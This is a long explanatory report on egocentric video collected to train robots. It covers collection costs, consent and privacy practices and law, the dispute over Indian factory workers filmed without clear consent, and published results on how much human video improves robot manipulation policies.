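If people did the rest at Ego4D's rates, de-identification would take 1,560 hours and annotation about 68,000. For automated processing, I assume that people spend one hour checking each usable hour of video, enough to watch it twice at double speed. I also assume that computing costs 30 yuan per usable hour, based on the newsletter's estimate of tens of yuan for robot data.

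| Item | Ego4D's rates: labour hours | Ego4D's rates: yuan | Automated: labour hours | Automated: yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 1,250 | 31,250 | 1,250 | 31,250 |
| De-identification | 1,560 | 39,000 | Included in checking | Included in checking |
| Annotation | 68,000 | 1,700,000 | Included in checking | Included in checking |
| Checking | Included above | Included above | 1,000 | 25,000 |
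| Cameras | None | 9,750 | None | 9,750 |
| Computing | None | Not counted | None | 30,000 |
| Total | 70,810 | 1,780,000 | 2,250 | 96,000 |

A usable hour costs 1,780 yuan (about $254) at Ego4D's rates and 96 yuan (about $14) with automated processing. These figures are hypothetical budgets at Chinese wages, so they don't show what Ego4D itself cost. Automated descriptions are also usually much less detailed than Ego4D's, so the two costs are not for equivalent data.

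Both totals leave out recruitment, supervision, premises, software development and profit. The automated total is therefore a minimum, and it is already close to the lowest sale price of 100 yuan, so vendors who charge that little can hardly be paying for much human labelling.

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the automated budget.

| Change | Total in yuan |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
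| Wearers get a 10-yuan supplement instead of 25 yuan | 77,250 |
| 95% of the footage is usable | About 89,500 |
| 50% of the footage is usable | 120,600 |
| Each camera records for only one hour a day | 135,000 |
| The company recruits 1,200 people, at two staff hours each | 156,000 |
| 10% of the footage is usable | 383,000 |
| Everyone earns $25 an hour | 433,500 |
| People do the de-identification and annotation at Ego4D's rates | 1,780,000 |

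The amount of human annotation affects the cost most by far. Annotating at Ego4D's rate multiplies the total by more than 18, while paying everyone an American wage, seven times the Chinese one, multiplies it by four and a half. The share of footage that is usable matters much less unless it is very low. If the company paid only for usable footage, as Mifeng does, a lower share would hardly affect its costs, because the wearers would not be paid for the rest.

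Under the same assumptions, 1,000 hours sold at 300 yuan an hour bring in 300,000 yuan. Recording, cameras and computing cost 71,000 yuan. The rest would pay for about nine hours of checking and labelling per usable hour, with nothing left for other expenses. Ego4D's narrators would have needed four of those nine hours just to watch the video. The 500 to 700 yuan that ChinaTalk's expert cited for preparation would pay for 20 to 28 hours of work at the same wage, which is enough for fairly detailed labelling but less than half the work Ego4D received.

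## What do the people recorded agree to, and what do they get?

Ego4D's camera wearers gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time or cut scenes from their own video. Terms in 2026 vary much more. Some companies ask for a signature and pay extra for recording, while workers at three Indian factories say nobody told them what the video was for. Workers at two of these factories, near Delhi, received only a carton of mango drink in return.

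An employee asked to sign a consent form may not feel free to refuse, and withdrawing consent later doesn't delete copies that other people have already downloaded. The form also doesn't cover customers, colleagues or children who walk into view.

### Ego4D's rules

Each Ego4D team wrote its own privacy policy, but Grauman and colleagues describe what the policies had in common. Teams followed their institution's research rules, including independent ethics review where those rules required it. Camera wearers could ask questions before agreeing, leave the project at any time, and watch their own footage and remove parts of it. Teams had to respect other people's rights in private places and avoid filming sensitive areas or activities.

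The right to edit lets wearers delete a scene afterwards, such as an argument at home or the opening of a bank letter. But the average wearer recorded almost four hours, and would have needed as long to check it all at normal speed. It is unclear how many people watched all their footage.

Bystanders, who had not joined the project, were a harder problem. The universities generally blurred them in public footage, but the University of Minnesota's ethics board assumed a waiver of consent for bystanders filmed in public, for example in a shop, in a park or at a concert. The board reasoned that the camera recorded only behaviour anyone could have observed, and that the wearer didn't interact with these people or try to influence them.

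Grauman and colleagues also list Minnesota as the one site where public footage did not need de-identification, so some bystanders filmed there may be recognisable. The team did check every second of video for number plates, phone screens and bank cards. Bystanders in Minnesota still had less protection than those in Bristol or Pittsburgh.

### What newer datasets ask for

The terms of two large datasets from 2026 differ from Ego4D's in several ways.

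| | Ego4D | HubEgo-100K | RoboCap-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Each university's own | None by an institution | Not stated |
| Wearer's agreement | Informed consent, with details set by each site | Agreement to AI and robotics use | Signed consent form |
| Withdrawal | At any time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Editing one's own video | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Payment | Varied by site | Yes, amount not stated | On top of wages, amount not stated |
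| Who can use the video | People who sign Ego4D's licence | Anyone who gives credit | Anyone who gives credit |

HubEgo's contributors gave permission for developers to train and test AI models and robots on their recordings. Amirian and colleagues write that models trained on the footage may automate parts of the trades it shows, and that contributors agreed to this use. The paper doesn't reproduce the agreement, so it is hard to tell whether it mentions automation or only "AI and robotics". A hairdresser or bricklayer might understand those two wordings differently.

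A company collected HubEgo without running the project as an institutional study of human subjects, so nobody independent had to approve the consent form. This is probably lawful in the United States, where federal rules require ethics review mainly for federally funded research.

Amirian and colleagues describe HubEgo by answering a standard list of questions that many researchers now use when they publish data. They leave out the question about whether people who consented have a way to revoke their consent. They also write that Hub Labs will distribute the data without a fixed end date.

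RoboCap's wearers are employees recording during their normal shifts. Hughes and colleagues report that each took part voluntarily and signed an informed consent form. The workers get a payment on top of their regular wages, and the companies promise never to use the footage to judge an individual's performance. The released data doesn't name the worker, employer or site. Hughes and colleagues leave compliance with labour and privacy law to the partner operating in each country, so a worker's protection depends partly on that partner.

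The promise about performance is valuable because a manager could easily use video of workers' hands to see who works slowest. But it is hard to hold other people to a promise they never made. RoboCap's licence allows any use that gives credit, so a developer could train a model on the video to measure how fast other people sew. The recorded workers would be fairly safe from this because the footage doesn't include their names, but workers elsewhere might not be.

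Small projects also differ in how they handle approval and consent. *EgoTools* (2026), which presents a dataset of tool use, states that its makers sought no formal ethics approval. They did get consent for recording, annotation and release, and they publish the narrators' original voices only if the release permission covers them. Because the voice needs separate permission, a person can contribute video of their hands without having their voice published.

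### A packer in Karur

NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes three men handing out GoPros and smart glasses at Texworth, a textile factory in the southern Indian city of Karur. Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, who is packing aprons in plastic, is one of the people who put on a camera.

One worker interviewed by NPR had been told on three occasions to wear a camera. She said the company had never explained that the video would train robots to do her job, and she learned this from the reporter during the interview.

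Kirubakaran has worked there for ten years, six days a week, from about 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. She earns $90 a month, roughly 40 cents an hour. Her husband drives a rickshaw, and they have raised two sons. She told NPR that this is the only job she knows how to do.

NPR also visited Objectways, a company in Karur that collects this kind of video and sells it to AI developers. It fills at least four buildings and appears to be one of the town's biggest white-collar employers. One floor looks like a three-bedroom house with Ikea-style furniture, and in its kitchen a woman, Rani N., films herself chopping onions. Elsewhere, young men with cameras on their heads use robot-like claws to screw lids on and off dozens of different bottles, repeating each task about 100 times.

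The people at Objectways were hired to make training data, so they almost certainly know its purpose, whereas Kirubakaran was hired to pack aprons. NPR reports that some workers in India sign up because they are paid by the hour for the recordings. It says many others seem to be in Kirubakaran's position but doesn't estimate how many.

Reporters found something similar at two garment factories near Delhi, run by the unconnected companies Pearl Apparel and Pearl Global Industries. In March and April 2026, both companies had staff wear cameras from Egolab, a start-up founded by two Indian teenagers. The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back*, first published on openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 workers at the two companies.

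The explanations kept changing. Human resources staff told some workers that clients would see the quality of their sewing and order more, which would raise everyone's pay. One supervisor said the video was for training, without saying who or what it would train. A manager at Pearl Apparel admitted that senior management hadn't told the human resources department either. A few tailors eventually opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips that included everything they had said.

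Egolab claimed in its sales documents that workers join voluntarily and can withdraw at any time. But the workers interviewed for Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* said nobody had asked for their consent, orally or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations replied that the company had taken consent "in our own way", then stopped answering calls.

The factories got a report on their own staff. A sample report from Egolab names a best and a worst worker, puts idle time at 2.2 hours a day, and notes that people from different stations had gathered near one camera between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m. RoboCap's makers rule out using footage this way.

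Build AI, the American company that published Egocentric-10K and Egocentric-100K, bought Egolab in March. The Pearl recordings show that Build AI's newer footage may include people who never knowingly agreed to take part. The recordings can't be part of those two datasets, which came out in 2025.

### Can an employee refuse?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, thinks employees are unlikely to be able to consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because they may fear what will happen if they refuse. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the Board therefore says employers should find another legal basis for most uses of staff data.

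The guidelines allow exceptions, and one of their examples is about filming. A crew wants to film in part of an office, so the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Anyone who objects gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during filming and isn't penalized. The consent of those who agree is then valid.

A factory could follow the same principle by letting people who decline keep the same work, pay and treatment. That would have changed a lot at Pearl Apparel. The Wire reports that a worker there, given the pseudonym Veena Devi, took the camera off because it hurt her head. Her supervisor kept asking her to wear it until she put it back on.

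The rules matter to RoboCap because its 11 countries include Spain, which applies the GDPR, and Britain, which has kept a very similar law. Under the guidelines, extra pay doesn't automatically invalidate consent, but the company has to be able to show that people were still free to refuse. A signed form is weak evidence of that if the employer handed it out.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers data such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the hand or face. Before collecting such data, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The law allows employers to make signing this release a condition of employment, but European regulators would probably not accept a signature obtained that way as consent.

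The Illinois law is stricter in other respects. It bars companies from selling or otherwise profiting from biometric identifiers, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

It is unclear whether the law applies to head-camera video. The law excludes ordinary photographs but covers scans of hand geometry. RoboCap's data includes a 3D model of the wearer's hands in every frame, which could well count as such a scan. But in a 2024 case against Meta, a US appeals court ruled that the law doesn't cover face measurements that can't identify anyone. Someone suing over a hand model would presumably have to show that it could identify them.

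India's 2023 Digital Personal Data Protection Act also requires free and informed consent. Egolab says in its documents that its collection complies with the Act, but that claim means little so far because the government delayed most of the Act's privacy provisions, including those on consent, until mid-2027.

Even then, section 7(i) will let employers process personal data without consent for the purposes of employment or to protect themselves from loss (Pasi, 2026, *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap*). Pasi thinks this could plausibly cover Egolab's productivity reports, but not selling the footage to AI companies, because the sale has nothing to do with employing anyone. That reading seems right, although no court could have tested it yet.

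In *Why Employment Surveillance Clauses Are Void, Not Just Risky, Under DPDP Regime* (2026), the lawyers Saruparia and Kachhawaha write that Indian employment contracts now routinely allow companies to log keystrokes and track emails, and argue that such clauses have no legal force under the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act. If they are right, a factory couldn't avoid the Act's rules by adding a clause about head cameras to its contracts. In any case, The Wire reports that fewer than 20% of India's factory employees have a written contract.

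The workers near Delhi had little help from the law, but they refused by taking the cameras off, switching them off or not putting them back on after going to the toilet. One manager said nobody wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift. During the same weeks, strikes over wages spread through the region, and staff at Pearl Global stopped work twice. Both factories dropped the cameras after about two weeks. The effect of the refusals is hard to separate from that of the strikes, but many people were refusing at once, which must have made it riskier to punish any one of them.

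### Withdrawing after the data is out

People can withdraw fairly simply before a dataset is made public, because one organisation holds the files and can delete them. After that, withdrawal depends on who has copies. Aya Data, a company that collects egocentric video for clients, warns that a right to withdraw is useful only if the organisation holding the data knows what withdrawal requires.

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A person who withdraws can have the data erased unless the company has another legal ground for keeping it. If the company has published the data, it must also take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to tell others using it that the person wants the copies erased. Withdrawal does not make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful. India's Act has similar rules that have not yet taken effect.

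HubEgo and RoboCap are available under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which is irrevocable, so someone who has downloaded the video can keep using it under the licence even if the publisher later takes it down. The licence covers copyright and does not grant permission on behalf of the people in the video. A contributor could still use privacy law against a company that holds a copy, but they would first have to find out which companies have one.

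Hub Labs could find and delete one person's videos from HubEgo, because each contributor has a code that stays the same across all their episodes. It could also write to everyone who downloaded the dataset directly, because they fill in a form with their name, organisation and country. It couldn't reach people who got a copy from someone else, which the licence allows.

Ego4D's signed licences give its consortium a better record of who has the videos, but other datasets reuse them. *EgoSchema* (2023), a set of test questions about Ego4D footage, answers the standard question about revoking consent by referring readers to Ego4D's privacy procedures. A camera wearer who withdrew consent would have to rely on their university telling the consortium, and on every project that had reused their video then being told.

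Once a developer has trained a model on the video, deleting the files doesn't change the model. The only sure way to remove one person's influence is to train it again without them, and that would make almost no difference to what it can do. HubEgo's median contributor recorded 21.3 minutes out of 10,124 hours:

0.355 ÷ 10,124 ≈ 0.0035%

So an individual who withdraws can stop strangers from watching the inside of their home, but can't stop a robot from learning their trade.

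In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that regulators can't assume a trained model is anonymous and have to ask how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, regulators can order the company to delete the dataset or even the model. This could help people who were never asked for consent. It is less useful to someone who agreed and then changed their mind, because the training was lawful when it took place.

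Sony AI's FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people released in 2025, avoids part of this problem. Sony designed it to test whether image models work equally well for different groups of people, and its terms generally bar developers from training models on it. If someone withdraws, Sony can remove their pictures from later versions, and few models should already have learned from them. People who withdraw keep their payment. Sony also used software to erase bystanders who hadn't consented from the photographs.

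FHIBE shows that a company can get specific consent from people in many countries. But FHIBE is a test set, so it can be small, and a robot developer who wants 100,000 hours of video for training can't copy the rule that makes FHIBE's withdrawals effective. The developer could still state a clear purpose, pay people whether or not they stay in the dataset, and publish a way to leave.

### Bystanders and families

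Researchers can rarely ask everyone who passes a camera in public for permission. In *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of how people react to robots in transit areas, the researchers wore signs with a camera symbol and the words "recording for research". Nobody came up to ask about the recordings or to object. People may not have minded, or they may have been in a hurry or not read the signs.

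Researchers can also film fewer people. For *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of whether models can remember what a wearer saw, the team scheduled public activities at quiet times and avoided places where people expect privacy. It cut any conversation with an outsider and any indoor scene that showed the face of someone who hadn't consented. It kept outdoor scenes with passers-by but blurred their faces, and a person checked the blurring. These rules are stricter than Minnesota's waiver, and they suggest that a study can protect bystanders without asking each of them for consent.

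Commercial recordings are often made in places where the wearer has to deal with people outside the project. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, describes a grocer, Nagraj, who wears a camera in his shop for the American staffing app Instawork. The camera films his customers paying at the counter, but only Nagraj is paid for the recording. Shao raises the same concern about Memories.ai's paid network, whose cameras can record colleagues and passers-by.

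In homes, the people most often on camera are the wearer's own family. *Ego-OSCAR* (2026), which describes a two-camera headset and 1,462 recordings of cooking, laundry and other routines, reports that contributors recorded only in places where the owner had given permission. Household members and visitors still appear in the footage, though software blurs their faces and any screens before release. The owner's permission doesn't mean that everyone filmed agreed, and a teenager or a lodger may have had no say.

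HubEgo goes further by removing footage in which its software detects children or other people's faces, and by leaving out care tasks performed on another person. If the software detects people, both approaches protect them from whoever downloads the dataset, but not from the staff and contractors who handle the original recordings. Relatives may also recognise a kitchen or a tattooed hand without seeing a face.

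People who appear in a recording sometimes get more protection than the worker who makes it. Pronto, an Indian app for booking household help, ran a trial in which its cleaners wore cameras in customers' homes. The company says customers could choose whether to allow the cameras. Pasi notes that Pronto's privacy rules all concern the customer and barely mention the cleaner wearing the camera. India's technology ministry is looking into the trial.

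Under European law, a company that films bystanders without their consent needs another legal basis, usually that its interests outweigh theirs, and the bystanders can object. They can do so only if they know who was filming, which is a good reason for a sign or a visible logo on the camera. In India, bystanders, like the workers, will have to wait for the delayed provisions to take effect.

### Exploitation or extra income?

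Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a Bengaluru research group that studies technology and society, told NPR that making people record themselves without explanation is "exploitation of labor". India's oldest trade union said that using workers to build automation tools adds to the exploitation they already face, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026).

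Part of the complaint is about who gets the money. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation which found that factories were paid to let companies record their workers, many of whom didn't fully know how the video would be used or that it could be sold.

People who take on recording as paid work often describe it more favourably. According to Kava's report, which also ran in The News Minute, the Bengaluru vendors at first earned 300 rupees (about $3) an hour, nearly eight times what Kirubakaran earns for an hour of packing. Several vendors said the recruiters had told them robots might one day do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor with a shop in the market, had agreed anyway. "Doesn't feel okay," she said. "But we are getting paid for it now, so we are doing it."

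She gave informed consent, and because she is self-employed, no employer was pressing her to accept. She was free to make the bargain, good or bad, in a way that Kirubakaran was not.

Most of the people reporters have interviewed in China also took recording as a job. Gao Bo, the mother in Shandong who films her housework, told Rest of World that it lets her earn money while looking after her teenage son. "No one had paid me to cook and do laundry before," she said. Her flat is now spotless because she cleans it every day for the camera.

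Wang Yanan, the former delivery rider, usually makes 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, or about $860 to $1,000, according to Yicai Global. His income drops to around 5,000 yuan when tasks are fewer or harder, but he considers the job a good one for a small Chinese city. Many companies hire people like him through outsourcing firms. The head of one data business expects the work to keep moving to smaller cities, where land and labour are cheaper.

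The work can be dull and may not last. MIT Technology Review spoke to a medical student in Nigeria, whom it calls Zeus, who earns $15 an hour recording chores with an iPhone on his head. That is a good income there, but he finds ironing clothes for hours boring and would prefer a job that makes him think. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026), an account of a New York Times visit to Objectways, says in its headline that the new jobs will exist only "for a while".

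### Will robots take these jobs?

The heads of two Indian data companies, who both earn money from the recordings, disagree about whether robots will take people's jobs. Ravi Shankar of Objectways accepts that some jobs will go, but argued in Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* that this would free people for better things. Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs denies that robots will steal jobs, and Dawn quotes his prediction that a welder in India could one day manage a welding robot in Prague. Neither explains how a packer like Kirubakaran would get one of the better jobs.

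Kapoor and Shankar do agree that robots will cost more than people in India for now. NPR mentions a household robot that sells for $20,000, more than 18 times the $1,080 Kirubakaran earns in a year. A robot could work two or three shifts, but it would also need repairs and electricity, which is expensive and unreliable in parts of India. Objectways runs on large generators. The $20,000 robot is built for homes, and a factory model might cost more.

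Shankar says his Indian clients want robots mainly for jobs they struggle to fill, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting solar panels in remote places and taking the stems off chillies. If his clients are typical, the first robots in India would replace few current workers.

This comparison leaves out competition from abroad. At $15 an hour, $20,000 is about eight months of full-time pay in the United States, so a robot that could sew or pack would be worth buying there much sooner. Goods that an American company now imports could then come from a factory closer to its customers. An Indian garment worker could lose her job this way even if a robot never became cheaper than she is. Nobody in these reports estimates how likely this is, and it would depend on shipping costs and tariffs as well as on robots.

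It also assumes that the robots will work. One expert told Rest of World that training them on egocentric video is not a "super-crazy idea" but is "very unproven". The tailors are sceptical. One told Scroll that stitching a shirt might be easy, but asked whether a robot could ever make a coat properly.

The fear is still reasonable, because the people affected would have little to fall back on if it came true. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, told NPR that India would have to retrain workers and find them new work, and that he doubts its policies could adapt fast enough. Some 600 million people in India are working or looking for work.

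Better consent forms wouldn't solve this part of the problem. Even if a tailor refuses to wear a camera, a robot can learn to sew from thousands of other people and threaten her job. If she accepts, her few hours of video hardly speed this up, and she gets paid. Each person therefore has a reason to agree, even if they would all be better off if they refused together or held out for more money.

Kapoor told Scroll that the recordings affect workers as a group, and argues for collective data rights for this reason. A union could, for instance, negotiate over what the footage is used for, who may buy it and whether workers get a share of the sale price. Caitrin Lynch, an anthropologist at Olin College of Engineering in Massachusetts, told openDemocracy that developers should ask workers which technology they would welcome before deciding what to build.

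## How much do models gain from the recordings?

Training on human video usually improves a robot policy, especially when developers have little robot data or the robot has to work somewhere unfamiliar. The gain varies widely. Success rates rose by one or two percentage points in one simulated test, and from 0% to 90% in a test with new objects on a real robot. In all the tests of egocentric video below, the policies that worked had also learned from some robot data.

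More hours help too, but each further step of improvement takes about twice as much video as the last. Unsuitable video can hurt performance. Policies that learned from raw Ego4D clips did worse than policies that learned from robot data alone, and did better only after researchers removed three-quarters of the footage.

### How a video can train a robot

Human video contains no robot commands, but developers can still use it in three ways, which they often combine.

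Developers can use the recordings to train a network to convert images into visual features, which are lists of numbers. For example, the network might learn to predict what happens next in a video, which requires it to detect where the hands and objects are. Developers then connect the network to a policy and train the policy on robot recordings, from which it no longer has to learn what a cup looks like.

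*Ego Guidance* uses a recent version of this idea. Its model takes a frame and a short description of the current step, and predicts the features of a slightly later frame. For robot recordings, it also predicts the robot's movements. Both predictions depend on the same main network, so training on human video can improve the predicted movements even though the video contains no robot commands.

Developers can also convert hand motion into robot motion, which engineers call retargeting. Software estimates where the wrist and fingers are in each frame. For a two-fingered gripper, it treats a point on the hand as the gripper's tip. For a robot hand, it searches for joint angles that bring the robot's fingers close to the person's finger positions without exceeding the robot's limits.

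Finally, developers can co-train a policy on both human video and robot data, so that the robot examples supply what the video lacks. For instance, it is hard to tell from video how far a hand has closed around an object, so a policy may have to learn when to close its gripper from robot data alone.

### EgoMimic step by step

Kareer, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *EgoMimic*, combined retargeting and co-training. One of their tasks was to put a small plush toy in a bowl, tip it out and start again, using a robot with two arms. The method works like this:

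1. A person wearing Aria glasses does the task 1,400 times in an hour. An operator steers the robot through it 270 times in two hours. The robot has an identical pair of glasses where its eyes would be, so both sets of images come from the same kind of camera.
2. The glasses track the person's hands and the position of their head.
3. Software removes the effect of head movement. A hand that stays still seems to move when the wearer looks away, so the software recalculates each hand position as the camera would have measured it at the start of the movement.
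4. Software rescales the positions. People and robots tend to reach for different parts of the table, so it subtracts each group's average position and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.
5. Software blacks out the hands and robot arms in the images and draws a red line over each to show its direction.
6. One network trains on both kinds of example. From the person it learns to predict where the hand will go. From the robot it learns to predict where the gripper will go and how the arm's joints will turn.
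7. The robot moves according to the predicted joint angles.

The calculation for head movement is:

aᵢ = Tₜ⁻¹ Tᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the hand's position relative to the camera at moment i. Tᵢ converts it into a position in the room, and Tₜ⁻¹ converts that into a position relative to the camera at the starting moment t. The network has to predict the result, aᵢ.

During training, the network adjusts itself to reduce the sum of three errors:

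L = L(hand) + L(gripper) + L(joints)

The video directly affects only the first of these errors. But almost all of the network is shared, so learning to predict hands also changes the part that computes the joint angles.

The table compares the results with ACT, an established method for imitating demonstrations. In the toy task, the robot repeats the task for 40 seconds and scores points, so there is no success rate.

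| Task | ACT, robot data only | EgoMimic, robot data only | EgoMimic with human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy in bowl | 39 points | 68 points | 128 points |
| Folding a T-shirt | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| Packing groceries | 22% | 28% | 30% |

Kareer and colleagues report scores 34% to 228% higher than ACT's across the three tasks, but ACT uses a different network. Adding human video raised their own network's scores by 10% to 88%. On the grocery task, it led to only one more success in 50 attempts.

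Without the rescaling in step four, the toy score fell from 128 points to 79, not far above the 68 that the network got with no human video.

The team also compared an hour of human video with an hour of teleoperation. EgoMimic scored 128 points with two hours of robot data and one of human video, while ACT scored 74 with three hours of robot data. Part of that difference comes from the network, so it is fairer to compare the gains from the third hour, which were 60 points for EgoMimic and 35 for ACT. Human video still added more, probably because a person could do the task about ten times as often in an hour as a teleoperator could. For groceries the ratio was only about two to one, because someone had to reset the scene after each attempt.

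Human video also helped the robot work in a new place. After the team added video of people doing the toy task against a different background and in different light, the robot scored 63 points in that setting without any robot data recorded there.

### Early results with Ego4D

The first tests of Ego4D's value to robots examined visual features. In 2022, Nair and colleagues trained a network called R3M on Ego4D. According to a review by Amirian and colleagues, the success rate rose from 34% to 42% when Ego4D replaced ImageNet's photographs and the training method stayed the same.

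A year later, Dasari and colleagues found that other collections were competitive with Ego4D, including ImageNet and the YouTube-sourced 100 Days of Hands. They concluded that the kind of images matters more than the number. If they are right, a developer who only wants a network to recognise hands and objects may not need to commission any video.

Another 2023 project, VC-1, used more than 4,000 hours of egocentric video. Extra data helped on average but not in every task, and adding variety helped more than adding volume. Amirian and colleagues, who summarise all three studies, have an interest in the finding about variety because they publish a dataset that they designed for it.

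### What 20,000 hours can do

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published test among these studies of how the volume of video affects performance, in *EgoScale*, a project led by Nvidia and separate from the data company of the same name. They pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, most of it from ordinary homes, shops and workshops. They then trained each model on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except rolling up a shirt, which had 20.

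The robots' average score rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 after 20,000, where 1 means completing every part of a task. The models also got steadily better at predicting people's hand movements in videos they had not seen:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

Here L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video. Zheng and colleagues define D in hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000 hours.

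According to this formula, every doubling of the video reduces the error by about 0.002. The robots' scores rose by almost 0.1 per doubling on average. Zheng and colleagues see "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true per doubling, but each added hour helps less as the dataset grows. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 hours takes 20 times as much new video as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and would cost 2 to 6 million yuan at the Chinese sale prices of 100 to 300 yuan an hour.

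The improvement also has to slow down eventually, because the formula reaches zero error at roughly 3 million hours. That limit is very rough, since the published numbers are rounded, but it is well below the 10 million hours that JD.com alone plans to collect. The larger collections presumably covered more places and objects as well, so the experiment can't separate the effect of volume from that of variety.

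When the model learned only from wrist movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Learning the angles of 22 finger and hand joints gave the most consistent results.

Zheng and colleagues also added a small set of matched recordings, in which people and a robot did the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of cameras in the same positions. The set contains about 50 hours of people and four hours of the robot. After training on these recordings too, the robot needed 100 human demonstrations of a new task but only one robot demonstration. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Models trained without the large collection, or without the matched recordings, failed.

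Nvidia now uses this approach in its products. It trained GR00T N1.7, released in April, on more than 20,000 hours of egocentric video (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's developer site lists about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human video combined, plus 8,000 hours of simulation. N1.7's successor, GR00T 2, uses more than 400,000 hours, about 20 times as much as Zheng and colleagues tested.

### Fourteen hours of targeted video

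A few hours of recordings can be enough if they show exactly what the robot's training lacks. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) started with π0.5, a model that takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. The company Physical Intelligence had already trained it on many robots and tasks. The researchers added three to five hours of human video for each of four tasks, 14 hours in total.

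| Task | What only the human video covered | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The percentages for spices and the dresser are success rates, and those for eggs are sorting accuracy. Before training on the human video, the robot could pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it did not sort them by colour.

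Kareer and colleagues then repeated the tests with models pretrained on less varied robot data. Human video did not help models that had no robot pretraining, or whose pretraining covered only a quarter of the usual variety of places and tasks. The gains were substantial at three-quarters of that variety, and larger when the pretraining also included data from other types of robot. As the variety increased, the model's internal features for human and robot images became more alike, which may be why it could apply what it learned from people.

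This seems to conflict with the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose models trained first on human video and later on robot data. But Zheng and colleagues used over a thousand times as much video, at a different stage of training. A model that gets only a few hours of human video may need a lot of training on robot data first.

Nvidia reports a similar gain from targeted video in its *GR00T N1.5* tests. A robot succeeded with new objects 15% of the time at first and 55% after extra training that included human videos of those objects.

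These results are probably the best argument for commissioning video, since hardly anyone will have uploaded footage of the particular kitchen where a robot has to work. They are much weaker evidence for the value of thousands of hours of general footage, because Kareer and colleagues asked people to repeat the test tasks and keep their hands in view, so nearly every minute was relevant.

### Human video compared with robot data

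*HumanScale* pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of egocentric human video and another of the same design on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. In new recordings of those tasks, the models predicted the robot's movements almost equally well, with errors of 0.0067 after human video and 0.0071 after robot data. In 25 other tasks, the error was 0.0204 after human video, about 20% lower than the 0.0254 after robot data.

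The abstract gives more striking figures, including a success rate 90 percentage points higher with unfamiliar objects. These are gains over a baseline that had neither kind of pretraining, though the abstract reads as if they were also gains over robot data. The baseline succeeded 40% of the time with familiar objects and never with unfamiliar ones, while the model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5% and 90% of the time. The team doesn't report a real-world test against the model pretrained on robot data.

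On the 25 unfamiliar tasks, the first 100 hours of human video reduced the error slightly more than the next 4,900 hours did. The first 100 hours cut it from about 0.027 to 0.0234, and the next 4,900 cut it to 0.0204.

The same number of hours can also contain different numbers of examples. A hundred hours contained about 45,000 human movements but only 8,000 robot ones, because robots move slowly and often stand idle. A buyer who pays by the hour therefore gets more examples from human recordings, but these counts don't show which kind of example improves a model more.

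Human video doesn't remove the need for robot data. In *EgoVLA* (2025), a model trained only on human video failed every time on a simulated humanoid robot, even at tasks shown in the videos. Amirian and colleagues cite another project, DexWild, in which too much human video relative to robot data made the policy worse.

The advantage also shrinks with more robot data. Richard Li and colleagues, in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, added 28 hours of cooking video to demonstrations of six robot tasks. Each robot environment had its own object and background, with 50 demonstrations per task.

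| Robot environments | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

The robot did as well with five environments and human video as with ten environments and no human video. The 28 hours of video therefore replaced about 250 robot demonstrations per task, or 1,500 across all six tasks. Adding the video gained almost 30 percentage points with three environments, but 12.5 with ten.

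### Why more hours can make a policy worse

*Ego Guidance* trained policies on Ego4D combined with about 230 hours of robot recordings from DROID, and tested them on simulated tasks with changes such as different lighting or camera positions. Policies trained on both raw Ego4D and the robot data did worse than policies trained only on the robot data. Removing unsteady footage made them at most slightly better than the robot-only policies. Also removing footage without a visible hand, which left 975 of the 3,976 hours, gave the best result.

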